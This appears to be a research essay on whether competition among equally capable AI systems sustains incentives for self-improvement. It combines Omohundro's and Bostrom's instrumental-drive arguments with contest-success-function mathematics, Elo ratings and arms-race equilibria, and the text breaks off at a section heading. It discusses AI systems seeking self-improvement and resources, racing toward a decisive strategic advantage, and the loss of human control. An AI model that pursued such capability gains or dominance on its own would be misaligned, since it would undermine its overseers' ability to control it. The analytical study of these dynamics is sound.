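# Whether Rivalry Among Comparably Capable AI Systems Keeps Returns to Cognition from Saturating

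## Why would a rival change how much intelligence is worth?

Returns to cognition are how much better an agent gets at achieving its goals when its ability to think, plan and predict increases. An agent is anything that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a person, a company or an AI system. For many goals these returns saturate, meaning that past some point further capability adds almost nothing. A calculator that already multiplies correctly, for example, would gain nothing from a deeper understanding of arithmetic. One argument about advanced AI holds that competing systems of roughly equal ability would not reach this point, because a small gain in ability would keep shifting the odds between them. If that is right, an AI system with rivals has reason to keep making itself smarter long past the point where its task alone would justify the effort.

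Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, studied a different quantity, returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. A system might improve itself easily and still have no use for the extra intelligence, or it might need far too many resources to gain intelligence that would be very useful to it.

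### The case for thinking better

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would try to improve itself. A more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning gives a system "better performance forever", while a good decision helps only once. His running example is a chess robot, which would rewrite its own software to play better chess and treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve.

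Omohundro argues that competitors push an agent toward consistency, and that a self-improving system would try to remove its weaknesses before anyone found them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, and an adversary who notices can make money from it. But this pressure ends once the agent has no exploitable inconsistencies left.

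In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a more guarded version. Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to help many kinds of agent with almost any final goal, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. Thinking also takes time, effort, storage and processing, and an agent would prefer to do less of it if it took too much of these. (Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its brain.) Some agents have goals that involve staying ignorant, or can make more credible commitments by knowing less. And some kinds of rationality are useless in a given situation. For example, an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by holding incoherent beliefs, so the value of making those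 beliefs coherent depends on who else is around.

Bostrom also picks out a special case in which enhancement would be worth an enormous amount. The agent's goals are fairly unbounded, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way this could happen: an intelligence explosion, in which AI at each level quickly makes the next level possible, could soon open a large gap between competitors. (It would also, on the same paper's account, raise the risk that nobody stays in control.)

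But the special case concerns agents that can get away from their rivals, and Bostrom says much less about those that can't. He observes in a footnote that a singleton, meaning an agent with no significant rivals, would lack the arms-race reasons for developing technology, which implies that rivals supply extra reasons. Elsewhere he warns that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if its competitors are similarly powerful, and that strategic considerations complicate the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

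### An opponent in place of a lock

Suppose an agent's only goal is to open one particular lock. Cutting its failure rate from 50% to 1% is worth a lot, but once it opens the lock every time, more skill adds nothing. Bostrom defines the value of information as the expected result of the best decision with it minus the expected result of the best decision without it. A fact or an extra hour of thought is therefore worth nothing if it would not change any decision.

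Saturation is rarely that complete. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep checking that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent would carry on as long as checking took no resources and it had nothing better to do. In practice, saturation depends on whether the small remaining gain is worth the resources needed to get it.

Now put an opponent where the lock was. This makes the situation a contest: what the agent gets depends on its strength relative to that of others. Chess players measure relative strength with the Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the expected score between them, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

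$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

At parity, when the two are equally strong, the formula gives 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula is a contest success function, which turns the strengths or efforts of all contestants into each one's chance of winning. Such functions can differ in decisiveness, which is how strongly a given lead raises that chance.

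Against an opponent who never improves, further gains in strength eventually add little to the expected score. The first 200 Elo points of lead add 26 percentage points, while the step from 600 to 800 adds two. This happens even when strength has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that in a game without draws, a player's strength against a fixed opponent could rise arbitrarily high. Strength here is the Bradley-Terry parameter γ, under which A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. A player a million times as strong as its opponent loses about one game in a million, so making it ten million times as strong prevents less than one loss per million games.

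If the opponent keeps pace, however, the agent's expected score returns to 0.5 each time the rival catches up, and the agent's next 10 rating points again raise it from 0.500 to 0.514.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates both effects with a chess example. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game and, by the essay's calculation, victory in 99.8% of five-game matches. (The essay treats 0.94 as the share of games won, which is right only if there are no draws. Komodo would get the same score from 88 wins and 12 draws in 100 games.) A lead therefore compounds over a series, but at 99.8% Komodo has almost nothing left to gain against Carlsen, and only another program could make further strength worth having.

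### Where the argument comes from

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made an earlier version of this argument about animals. *The social function of intellect* (1976) begins with a story in which Henry Ford sends inspectors round the scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never fail. They report that the kingpins have years of life left, and Ford orders a cheaper specification. Natural selection should likewise trim surplus intellect, yet apes and humans are cleverer than finding food requires. Humphrey's explanation was that an animal's intellectual adversaries are members of its own community. If outwitting them brings more offspring, cleverness spreads and everyone's adversaries get cleverer, which creates an evolutionary "ratchet".

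Richard Alexander proposed that competition with other humans grew more important as our ancestors mastered the hostile forces of nature, until rival coalitions set off an arms race in social skill. Flinn, Geary and Ward describe his proposal in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (2005). A simulation in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012) produced the same dynamic, even though its individuals could only cooperate with or defect against a partner. Complex strategies selected for other complex strategies that could outwit them, and the best response kept changing from one generation to the next.

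Some researchers dispute this explanation of large brains. The review *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) grants that tactical deception is more frequent in primates with a relatively larger neocortex, but asks why any animal would live in a close-knit group if the others mainly exploit it. That is a fair objection to Humphrey's account of why primates are social, but less so to the claim that outwitting neighbours benefits an animal that already lives in a group. A bigger problem with applying the argument to AI is that an AI system's goal need not be relative to anything, whereas evolutionary fitness is relative by definition, since genes spread only by outdoing other genes.

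Machine-learning researchers train agents against improving opponents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), simulated agents learn by playing against others of comparable strength, which provides the right challenge at any skill level. This claim concerns how fast an agent learns and does not address how much the learning is worth to the agent afterwards.

No single author seems to have stated the whole argument. *Complexity no Bar to AI* comes closest, with the claim that small advantages on a task have "large real-world consequences, particularly in competitive settings". Its examples include a horse that wins by a fraction of a second and an investor with an edge of 1% a year, but it doesn't cover what happens when the competitors improve too. The rest of the argument has to come from Omohundro and Bostrom on reasoning as a means to almost any end, from Humphrey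 and Alexander on rivals as the main source of difficulty once nature stops being difficult, and from the mathematics of ratings.

### The argument in five premises

1. The agent's goal needs something contested, which a rival also needs and which they cannot both have in full.
2. The rival is near parity in the contest that decides who gets it.
3. The odds of winning respond most to a change in relative strength when the two sides are at parity.
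4. More cognition raises the agent's strength in that contest.
5. The gain from better odds exceeds the cost of the extra cognition.

It follows that more cognition brings more benefit. For returns never to saturate, all five premises must hold again at each new level of capability, which is a demanding condition.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks if the agents have alternatives to fighting, such as agreeing to divide the prize or deterring each other from trying to seize it. Evidence about bargaining and deterrence is therefore relevant to it.

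The evidence for premise 2 is the measured gap between leading systems, together with models of how such gaps evolve. The research organisation RAND modelled competing blocs and found that they converge under some conditions, while under others the gap grows irreversibly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues for convergence. It claims that, given current scaling practices, the returns to computing power diminish so strongly that even a company able to scale its models exponentially faster than others will eventually have little advantage in capabilities.

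Premise 3 holds for the Elo formula by construction, so the test is whether actual contests follow a curve of that shape. Possible exceptions include games that mostly end in stalemate and conflicts in which the defender has a large advantage.

Games give the best support for premise 4. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which the Elo rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor. This can be written as $R = a + b\log_{10} C$, where C is compute. Bradley-Terry strength is proportional to $10^{R/400}$, so it grows as $C^{b/400}$, a power law. The lead over a rival then depends only on the ratio of the two compute budgets, so having twice the rival's compute gives the same rating lead at any scale. But the trend must fail as players approach the best possible play, which makes the strongest chess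 programs an important test. Strength may also not be a single quantity. *MAESTRO* (2023) notes that agents trained only against copies of themselves can cycle, forgetting how to beat their earlier versions.

Premise 5 concerns whether a gain in ability is worth its price. Suppose a prize is worth 100 units and an agent's expected score is its chance of winning it. At parity, 10 extra Elo points are worth about 1.4 units, so the agent should pay no more than that for them. If the agent already has a lead as large as Komodo's over Carlsen, the same 10 points are worth 0.3 units. Even at parity, where the expected score is most sensitive to extra points, the gain can be too small to cover their cost. The diminishing returns in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* support premise 2 by keeping rivals close, but they weaken premise 5 by making any lead expensive. Automated traders offer a more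 direct test than any game, because their owners pay real money for very small leads.

### Who counts as a rival

Two agents are rivals over something when both need it, more for one means less for the other, and their relative strength affects who gets it.

Copies of an AI system that share a goal don't count as rivals by this test. If their goal is to eliminate a disease, it doesn't matter which copy finds the cure. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. Bostrom suggests that, for some purposes, software agents that can duplicate themselves are better counted by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that count, a thousand copies with the same final values would be one contestant. Copies that share code can still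 be rivals if their goals conflict, as when two copies of a chess program, each built to win its own games, play each other.

Systems with different goals are rivals only over something both need. Bostrom imagines one AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi. Neither cares about the other's project, so they could ignore each other indefinitely if there were enough computers for both. They become rivals when computers or energy run short. Bostrom thinks AIs with different goals would often need the same resources, because time, space, matter and free energy can serve almost any goal once technology is good enough. An agent that arrives after others have secured all the accessible resources may have nothing left to compete for.

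In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible "against good players". Getting better at chess stays valuable to the robot if those players improve along with it, but soon gains it little if they never improve. Even then, it could still gain by playing more games.

### The system's incentive and its developer's

Much of the writing on AI races concerns companies and states, whose incentives are separate from those of the systems they build. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft, models two laboratories whose household customers have a fixed set of tasks. Reliability on those tasks saturates, yet the laboratories go on training. If both stopped while equally capable, either could gain by taking a small step ahead, since in the model the benefit of a step of size ε is proportional to ε and its cost to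 ε², which is far smaller when ε is small. The result depends on the assumption that the first bit of training costs almost nothing. The laboratory is also the one with the incentive to get ahead, and the system it trains may have no goal beyond answering the question it is given.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats geopolitical rivalry in the same spirit, with a security payoff equal to a country's own AI capability minus a weighted share of its opponent's:

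$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j, \qquad \psi > 0$$

Under this formula, one more unit of capability always adds one unit of security, whether the two countries are equally capable or far apart. Returns never saturate because the formula is linear, not because the countries are at parity.

The two incentives can also diverge the other way. A company might have two of its own systems bid against each other for different clients and not care which wins. Each system would still benefit from being slightly cleverer than the other if its goal is to get the best result for its client.

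## Is the chance of winning most sensitive when the two sides are equal?

The argument's third premise is that extra strength changes the chance of winning most when the two sides are equal. Economists usually model contests with one of two formulas. The premise holds under both if strength grows by a percentage, but under only one if it grows by a fixed number of soldiers, dollars or chips. Under the other formula, an extra unit helps a side most while it is still behind, and an extra unit at parity helps less as both sides grow.

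Hirshleifer (1989) compared the two formulas in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. Both are contest success functions, which give the first side's chance of winning, $p_1$, based on the resources the two sides commit, $C_1$ and $C_2$. If the contest divides the prize, $p_1$ can instead represent the first side's share. Neither formula allows for a draw.

### When the gap decides

In the difference form, the chance of winning depends on how many units one side is ahead:

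$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\exp[k(C_2-C_1)]}$$

Here $k$ is the decisiveness. The slope of this curve is the gain from a little more $C_1$:

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial C_1} = k\,p_1(1-p_1) = k\left[\tfrac14-\left(p_1-\tfrac12\right)^2\right]$$

The squared term is zero only when $p_1$ is one half, which happens when the two sides are equal. So the slope is greatest there, at $k/4$, and falls towards zero as either side's advantage grows.

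The Elo formula is the difference form with ratings in place of resources and $k = \ln(10)/400$, or about 0.00576. That makes it easy to say how much one more rating point is worth:

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Gain from one more point (percentage points) | Share of the gain at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.133 | 92% |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.105 | 73% |
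| 400 | 0.909 | 0.048 | 33% |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 4% |

The peak is fairly broad. When a rival is 100 points behind, the agent keeps more than nine tenths of the incentive it would have at parity, and the incentive doesn't fall to half until the gap is about 306 points. The same figures apply to the weaker side. Hirshleifer shows that in the difference form, one more unit adds as much to the weaker side's chance of winning as to the stronger side's, however far apart they are.

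If each side's performance is its strength plus some luck, and the better performance wins, then a little extra strength is most likely to change the result when the sides are equal. It changes the result only if the side would otherwise have narrowly lost. Narrow losses are common between equals but rare in a mismatch, where the favourite usually wins comfortably.

*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) uses this more general version. Let $G$ be the distribution of the difference in luck, so that $p_1 = G(C_1-C_2)$. The slope is the density $g(C_1-C_2)$, which peaks at parity whenever $g$ is symmetric with a single peak at zero. This holds for a normal distribution as well as for the logistic one that Hirshleifer used.

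In fact the shape of the luck hardly matters if both sides draw it independently from the same distribution. If $f$ is the density of each side's luck, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$g(d) = \int f(x)\,f(x+d)\,dx \;\le\; \int f(x)^2\,dx = g(0)$$

for any gap $d$. So the slope is never greater than at parity, even if the luck is lopsided or has several peaks.

Some contests don't work like this, though. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2015), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, study two parties who spend money looking for evidence to put before an audience, such as a judge. Spending $R_i$ gives a party the chance $h(R_i)$ of finding a favourable piece of evidence, with diminishing returns. If the audience is unbiased and both parties' evidence is equally convincing, then

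$$p_1 = \tfrac12 + a\,[h(R_1)-h(R_2)]$$

for some positive constant $a$. The gain from another dollar is $a\,h'(R_1)$, which doesn't depend on the opponent's spending at all. The first dollar is worth the most whether the opponent has spent nothing or a fortune, and no change of units would put a peak at parity. An agent in such a contest has a rival in the full sense, since one side's gain is the other's loss, but the rival's improvement does nothing to restore the value of its own.

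### When the ratio decides

The more widely used formula is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying:

$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m+C_2^m}$$

Only relative size counts here, so 200 units against 100 give the same odds as two against one. Decisiveness is now the exponent $m$.

Suppose the rival has 100 units and $m$ is 1. An agent that grows from 50 units to 100 raises its chance of winning from one third to one half. Growing from 100 to 200 raises it by the same amount, from one half to two thirds, but takes 100 extra units instead of 50. On average, then, each unit adds twice as much to the chance of winning between 50 and 100 as between 100 and 200. The same ratio holds for any $m$, because an agent with half its rival's resources is as far below an even chance as an agent with twice its rival's resources is above it.

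The exact location of the peak follows from the slope:

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial C_1} = \frac{m\,p_1(1-p_1)}{C_1}$$

The top of this fraction peaks at parity, as in the difference form. But the agent's own resources are now on the bottom, so the slope starts falling earlier. Setting its derivative to zero gives $m(1-2p_1)=1$, or

$$p_1 = \frac{m-1}{2m}$$

which is below one half for every $m$. If $m$ is 2, the curve is steepest when the agent has 58% of its rival's resources and a 25% chance of winning. If $m$ is 3, this happens at 79% of the rival's resources, and if $m$ is 10, at 98%. So a very decisive contest comes close to satisfying the premise even in raw units. If $m$ is 1 or less, there is no such point, and every extra unit is worth less than the one before it, starting with the first.

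A bigger difficulty for the argument is that the slope at parity shrinks as two equal rivals grow together. It is $m/(4C)$, where $C$ is the amount each side has. With $m = 1$ and 100 units each, one more unit adds about 0.25 percentage points to the chance of winning. With 10,000 units each, it adds about 0.0025 points, which is 99% less, even though the two sides are still evenly matched.

One might hope that a different formula would avoid this. Ewerhart proves that no smooth one will, as long as it treats both sides alike, always rewards extra resources and depends only on their ratio. Any such curve is already flattening out at parity. (Alcalde and Dahm did find a formula that depends on the ratio and is steepest at parity, Ewerhart notes, but they had to give up smoothness.)

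Percentage improvements are another matter. Taking logarithms turns the ratio form into

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\exp[m(\ln C_2-\ln C_1)]}$$

which is the difference form again, with $m$ as its decisiveness and the logarithm of resources as its measure of strength. The slope with respect to $\ln C_1$ is $m\,p_1(1-p_1)$. This peaks at parity, at $m/4$, so a 1% improvement adds about $m/4$ percentage points there, whether each side has a hundred units or a billion.

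In the difference form, by contrast, a 1% improvement becomes more valuable as the rivals grow. With $k = 0.04$ and 100 units each, it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With 10,000 units each, a 1% improvement is 100 units and raises the chance from 50% to 98%. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) explains that the difference form arises when luck adds to a contestant's effort and the ratio form when luck multiplies it. Added luck does not grow with effort, so it matters less as contestants get stronger, while luck that multiplies effort matters equally at any strength.

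### The unit that the agent pays in

In chess, whether the expected score is most sensitive to strength when the players are equal depends on the scale used to measure strength. The Elo rating is the Bradley-Terry strength γ on a logarithmic scale, so both predict the same scores. The expected score is most sensitive at parity when strength is measured in Elo points. As a function of γ, however, it follows the ratio form with $m = 1$, so returns diminish from the start and the slope at parity is a quarter of the slope at zero.

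An agent buys computing power, data or time to think, rather than Elo points or γ themselves. These resources give it some capability, which then gives it some chance of winning. Returns can diminish at either step. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) treat the two steps separately for war. Soldiers, weapons and logistics combine into military capacity through what economists call a production function, and the two enemies' capacities then determine who is likely to win.

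The value of one more unit of resources is the product of the two steps. Take the trend in which a player's rating is $R = a + b\log_{10}C$, where $C$ is compute. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dC} = \frac{dp}{dR}\cdot\frac{dR}{dC}$$

At parity, the first factor is $\ln(10)/1600$, its highest possible value, and it stays there as long as the rival keeps up. The second factor is $b/(C\ln 10)$, which shrinks as compute grows. Their product is $b/(1600\,C)$. If ten times the compute adds 400 rating points and two systems have 1,000 chips each, giving one of them another chip would raise its chance of winning by 0.025 percentage points. With a million chips each, the gain would be a thousand times smaller.

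So an equally capable rival keeps returns from diminishing in the step from capability to winning, but doesn't affect the returns from resources to capability. Changing the unit of capability only moves the diminishing returns from one step to the other and leaves the overall return from resources to winning unchanged. The premise therefore depends on the unit in which the agent measures and acquires improvements. It supports the argument most when the resources needed for a 1% improvement stay roughly constant as the agent grows.

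That seems more plausible for better thinking than for more hardware. A system with a million chips must buy 10,000 more to grow by 1%, while a system with 1,000 chips needs only ten. A better algorithm that gets 1% more out of every chip raises either system's chance of winning by $m/4$ percentage points, and the cost of finding it does not obviously depend on the number of chips. Good algorithms may still get harder to find for other reasons.

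Battles offer some evidence that the quality of decisions can matter more than the size of the forces. Jia and Skaperdas report a statistical study by Rotte and Schmidt of what made attackers win. Better leadership raised an attacker's chance of victory by about 45 percentage points, better intelligence about the enemy by 26, and surprise by 14. An extra unit of force ratio, such as going from two-to-one to three-to-one, added only about five points, and superior technology had no clear effect. But the military historians who scored leadership and intelligence already knew who had won, which may have led them to rate the winners more highly, though Jia and Skaperdas mention evidence that this bias was not severe. I would trust the ranking of leadership above numbers more than the size of the gap.

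### Skill against luck

Decisiveness can be read as how much skill matters relative to chance. When $m$ or $k$ is close to zero, the outcome is nearly random, and getting stronger barely improves a side's chance of winning. As $m$ or $k$ rises, the stronger side wins more reliably. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls decisiveness a crucial determinant of the outcome.

The extreme case is a model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each army loses men at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, gives the equations for armies of size $x$ and $y$:

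$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\kappa y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\varphi x$$

If the soldiers on both sides are equally effective, $x^2-y^2$ stays constant during the battle, where $x$ and $y$ are the sizes of the two armies. An army of 1,001 would therefore wipe out an army of 1,000 and have about 45 men left. The model has no luck, so the larger army always wins. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper treats this as the limit of the ratio form as the exponent $m$ goes to infinity. The curve becomes a step, so one extra soldier decides the battle when the armies are exactly equal and makes no difference otherwise.

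Hwang warns against taking the step literally. Lanchester's equations approximate a random process well when the armies are large and unevenly matched, but poorly when they are nearly equal. A real battle between 1,001 and 1,000 equally good soldiers would be almost a coin toss. So the model is least reliable where it predicts the largest reward for a small lead.

High decisiveness makes the peak narrower as well as taller, which limits how much it helps the argument. Suppose an agent is already 10% ahead of its rival in the ratio form. With $m = 1$, another 1% of strength adds about 0.25 percentage points to its chance of winning. With $m = 10$, it adds about two. With $m = 100$, it adds less than 0.01, because the agent already wins more than 99.99% of the time. For a 10% lead, the incentive to improve is greatest when $m$ is about 16 and falls at higher values because the lead becomes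 safer.

Hirshleifer argues in the 2000 paper that success feeds on success, so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) similarly concludes that when groups seize and defend resources with no authority above them, the arrangement lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly. If this carries over to AI systems, parity is least likely to last in the contests where a small lead at parity helps most.

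### More than one rival

Both formulas extend to $n$ contestants with a single winner. The ratio form becomes

$$p_i = \frac{C_i^m}{C_1^m+C_2^m+\dots+C_n^m}$$

and the slope with respect to the logarithm of an agent's own resources is still $m\,p_i(1-p_i)$. If all $n$ contestants are equal, each wins with probability $1/n$, so the slope is

$$m\,\frac1n\left(1-\frac1n\right)$$

This is $0.25m$ for two contestants, $0.22m$ for three, $0.09m$ for ten and about $0.01m$ for a hundred. A small improvement is therefore worth less against many equal rivals than against one, at least for a prize of fixed size. With many rivals, the agent is usually too far from winning for a small improvement to change the result.

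Against nine equal rivals, an agent's chance of winning is still most sensitive to its strength when that chance is 50%, but the agent needs a large lead over each rival to reach that point. With $m = 1$, it must be nine times as strong as each, which corresponds to a lead of about 382 Elo points. As the agent pulls ahead from parity, each further 1% increase in strength therefore adds more to its chance of winning than the last, rising from $0.09m$ percentage points at parity to $0.25m$ at an even chance. When there are only two evenly matched rivals, whichever pulls ahead gains less from the next 1%.

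Adding equally capable rivals increases the gain from an improvement if the agent measures that gain relative to what it already expects to win. At parity with one rival, a 1% improvement raises its expected winnings by about $0.5m$ per cent, compared with $0.9m$ per cent with nine rivals. A company with a tenth of a market might well care more about this proportional gain, particularly if the market is larger because more companies serve it. And if the agent meets its rivals one at a time, as in a chess tournament, each match has the two-player slope, however many rivals there are.

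The formula for many contestants also assumes that the odds between any two of them don't depend on who else takes part. Jia and colleagues report that some empirical studies found this assumption false in many real contests. It would fail, for instance, if two contestants had the same strengths and weaknesses, because each would take wins mainly from the other.

### Which formula fits real contests?

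Hirshleifer preferred the difference form for many conflicts, for two reasons. First, in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything at all. Yet countries sometimes surrender without expecting to lose everything, since even an unopposed conqueror has trouble finding and carrying off all the spoils. His second reason was where the curve is steepest. He quotes the saying that "God is on the side of the larger battalions", and infers that a side gains most when it moves from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. Ewerhart finds a similar thought in the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that each partial success counts for more as a battle nears its tipping point.

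Even so, Hirshleifer thought different formulas suit different fights. He expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where the loser can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. By this reasoning, two programs playing a board game would be closer to the ratio form, while two companies competing for customers might be closer to the difference form.

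Hwang's dissertation compares the two forms using three battles. Suppose two soldiers beat one soldier two times in three. The difference form implies that 1,001 soldiers would also beat 1,000 two times in three, and that 2,000 would beat 1,000 practically every time. The ratio form implies that 1,001 against 1,000 is almost an even fight, and that 2,000 would beat 1,000 only two times in three. Both sets of predictions seem wrong, because one extra soldier can hardly matter that much in a large battle, and a two-to-one advantage probably matters more between armies than between three people.

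Hwang therefore built a family of formulas that includes the ratio and difference forms as special cases, and later published it as Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*. A parameter ρ determines the form, with 0 giving the difference form and 1 the ratio form. Using data on 315 European battles of the seventeenth century, the dissertation estimates ρ at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is close to the ratio form and far from the difference form. The two forms differed less in predictive accuracy. The fitted ratio form predicted the winner correctly in 213 battles and the difference form in 206, so both were wrong about a third of the time.

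Taken at face value, the estimated exponent of 0.70 for the seventeenth century means that each extra soldier added less to the chance of winning than the one before, with no peak near parity. For 188 observations from the Second World War, the exponent is 3.42, so the chance of winning rose fastest when a side had 84% of its enemy's strength. A 10% advantage would have raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 52% in the earlier battles and to 58% in the later ones.

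The seventeenth-century figures count men, while the later ones are ratios of "combat power", so the difference between their exponents doesn't show that war became five times as decisive. A head count is a rough measure of an army's strength, and rough measurement tends to make the curve look flatter than it is. Badly outnumbered commanders may also fight only when they have some other advantage, such as good ground, which would make the curve look even flatter.

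Hirshleifer also cites curves by the military historian Trevor Dupuy for fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The curves are steepest slightly away from equal forces, which Dupuy attributed to the German army's greater effectiveness. But a ratio form with an exponent of 3.42 would also be steepest slightly away from equal forces, so we can't tell from a small displacement which formula is right.

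Theory doesn't settle the question either. Jia and colleagues describe four ways to justify a contest success function: from assumptions about luck, from general principles, from the aims of someone who designs the contest, or from the details of a particular kind of competition. The ratio form can be justified in all four ways. The general principle behind it is that doubling everyone's effort leaves the odds unchanged, while the difference form assumes the same about adding an equal amount to everyone's effort. Each principle seems reasonable for moderate efforts but not for very large or very small ones.

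Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, relaxes the first principle by letting contestants start with some chance of winning even if they do nothing. In the simplest case each contestant's weight is $b + C^m$ instead of $C^m$, where $b$ is the head start. For two equal rivals, the gain from a percentage improvement is then proportional to

$$\frac{m}{4}\cdot\frac{C^m}{b+C^m}$$

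The sensitivity of the chance of winning to a percentage improvement is close to zero while both sides are weak, because the head starts decide nearly everything. It climbs towards $m/4$ as both sides get stronger. In this kind of contest, a percentage improvement therefore becomes more valuable as rivals advance together, instead of saturating, though the increase levels off once effort outweighs the head starts.

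Statistical tests have trouble telling logistic luck from bell-curve luck. Jia and colleagues cite a survey by Batchelder, which concluded that doing so would take an unrealistic amount of data, and a study of the 1986 baseball season that found hardly any difference between the two. For rivals near parity, the choice doesn't matter much. If a bell curve has the same slope at parity as the Elo formula, a 400-point lead reduces the value of another point to 35% of its peak, compared with 33% under Elo. The two differ by a large factor only at very large leads. At 1,200 points, another point is worth 0.4% of its peak value under Elo and less than 0.01% under the bell curve.

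The derivation closest to AI development uses an innovation tournament, which Jia and colleagues take from Baye and Hoppe. Several firms run experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs $e_1$ experiments against a rival's $e_2$ wins with probability $e_1/(e_1+e_2)$, which is the ratio form with $m = 1$. If two laboratories run 100 experiments each, one more experiment by either raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. If they run 1,000 each, the gain is about 0.025 points, and the prize would have to be ten times larger for the extra experiment to be worth as much.

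## What does an improvement buy when the rival improves too?

A slope such as $m/4$ gives the gain from an improvement when the rival doesn't change. Rivals usually respond, and their response can wipe out more than the gain. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 under the ratio form with $m = 1$, and each pays 1 per unit of strength. With 10 units each, both win half the time and net 40. If one raises its strength to 21.6 units, its best choice while the other stays at 10, it wins 68% of the time and nets 46.8. But the other's best reply is to increase to about 25 units. The first laboratory then wins slightly less than half the time and nets about 25, compared with 40 at the start.

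### Paying 25 to stay level

The two laboratories keep adjusting until neither can gain by changing its spending. At parity, one more unit raises the chance of winning by $m/(4C)$, where $C$ is what each side has, so it is worth $mV/(4C)$ for a prize of $V$. Each side buys units until this value has fallen to the price of a unit, which is 1. That gives

$$C = \frac{mV}{4}$$

With $m = 1$ and a prize of 100, each side spends 25, still wins half the time, and nets 25 on average. If they had spent nothing and split the prize, each would have kept 50.

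Neither laboratory gains by stopping alone, though. A laboratory that spent nothing against a rival's 25 would lose every time. Even cutting back from 25 to 15 would save 10 but lower its expected winnings by 12.5. Two laboratories that started at zero would not stay there either. Hirshleifer points out that in the ratio form, the smallest expenditure against an opponent who spends nothing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so peace is never an equilibrium. Both laboratories would gain by stopping together, but they would need an agreement to do so.

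The private and collective returns are therefore very different. The last unit a laboratory buys raises its expected winnings by 1, which just covers the price, but lowers the rival's by 1, so the pair is poorer by the full price of the unit. The two sides waste more when the contest is more decisive, and at $m = 2$ each spends 50 and nets nothing. Above $m = 2$, if both sides spent $mV/4$, each would spend more than it expects to win and would do better by dropping out, so this is no longer an equilibrium.

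Better thinking might instead make each unit of spending go further. Suppose an algorithm doubles the strength that a laboratory gets for its money, again with $m = 1$ and a prize of 100. After both sides have adjusted their spending, the results are:

| Who has the algorithm | Each side spends | First laboratory nets | Second laboratory nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Only the first | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
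| Both | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The algorithm is worth 19.4 to the first laboratory for as long as the second lacks it. Once both have it, each is back at 25, where it began, but a laboratory that gave the algorithm up would fall to 11.1. Each therefore still has a good reason to keep the improvement and to look for the next one. The argument about rivalry depends only on that reason, not on whether the rivals benefit overall.

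When strength gets cheaper, rivals also spend the savings on more strength. If a unit costs 0.5 instead of 1, each side still spends 25 but gets 50 units instead of 25. At a price of 0.01, each gets 2,500 units and still wins half the time. By contrast, an agent whose only goal was to open a lock would keep the savings once the lock opened every time. This is the best argument that rivalry prevents saturation. But total spending depends on the size of the prize, so the rivals stop getting stronger if the prize stops growing and strength stops getting cheaper.

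### Equal rivals who don't bother

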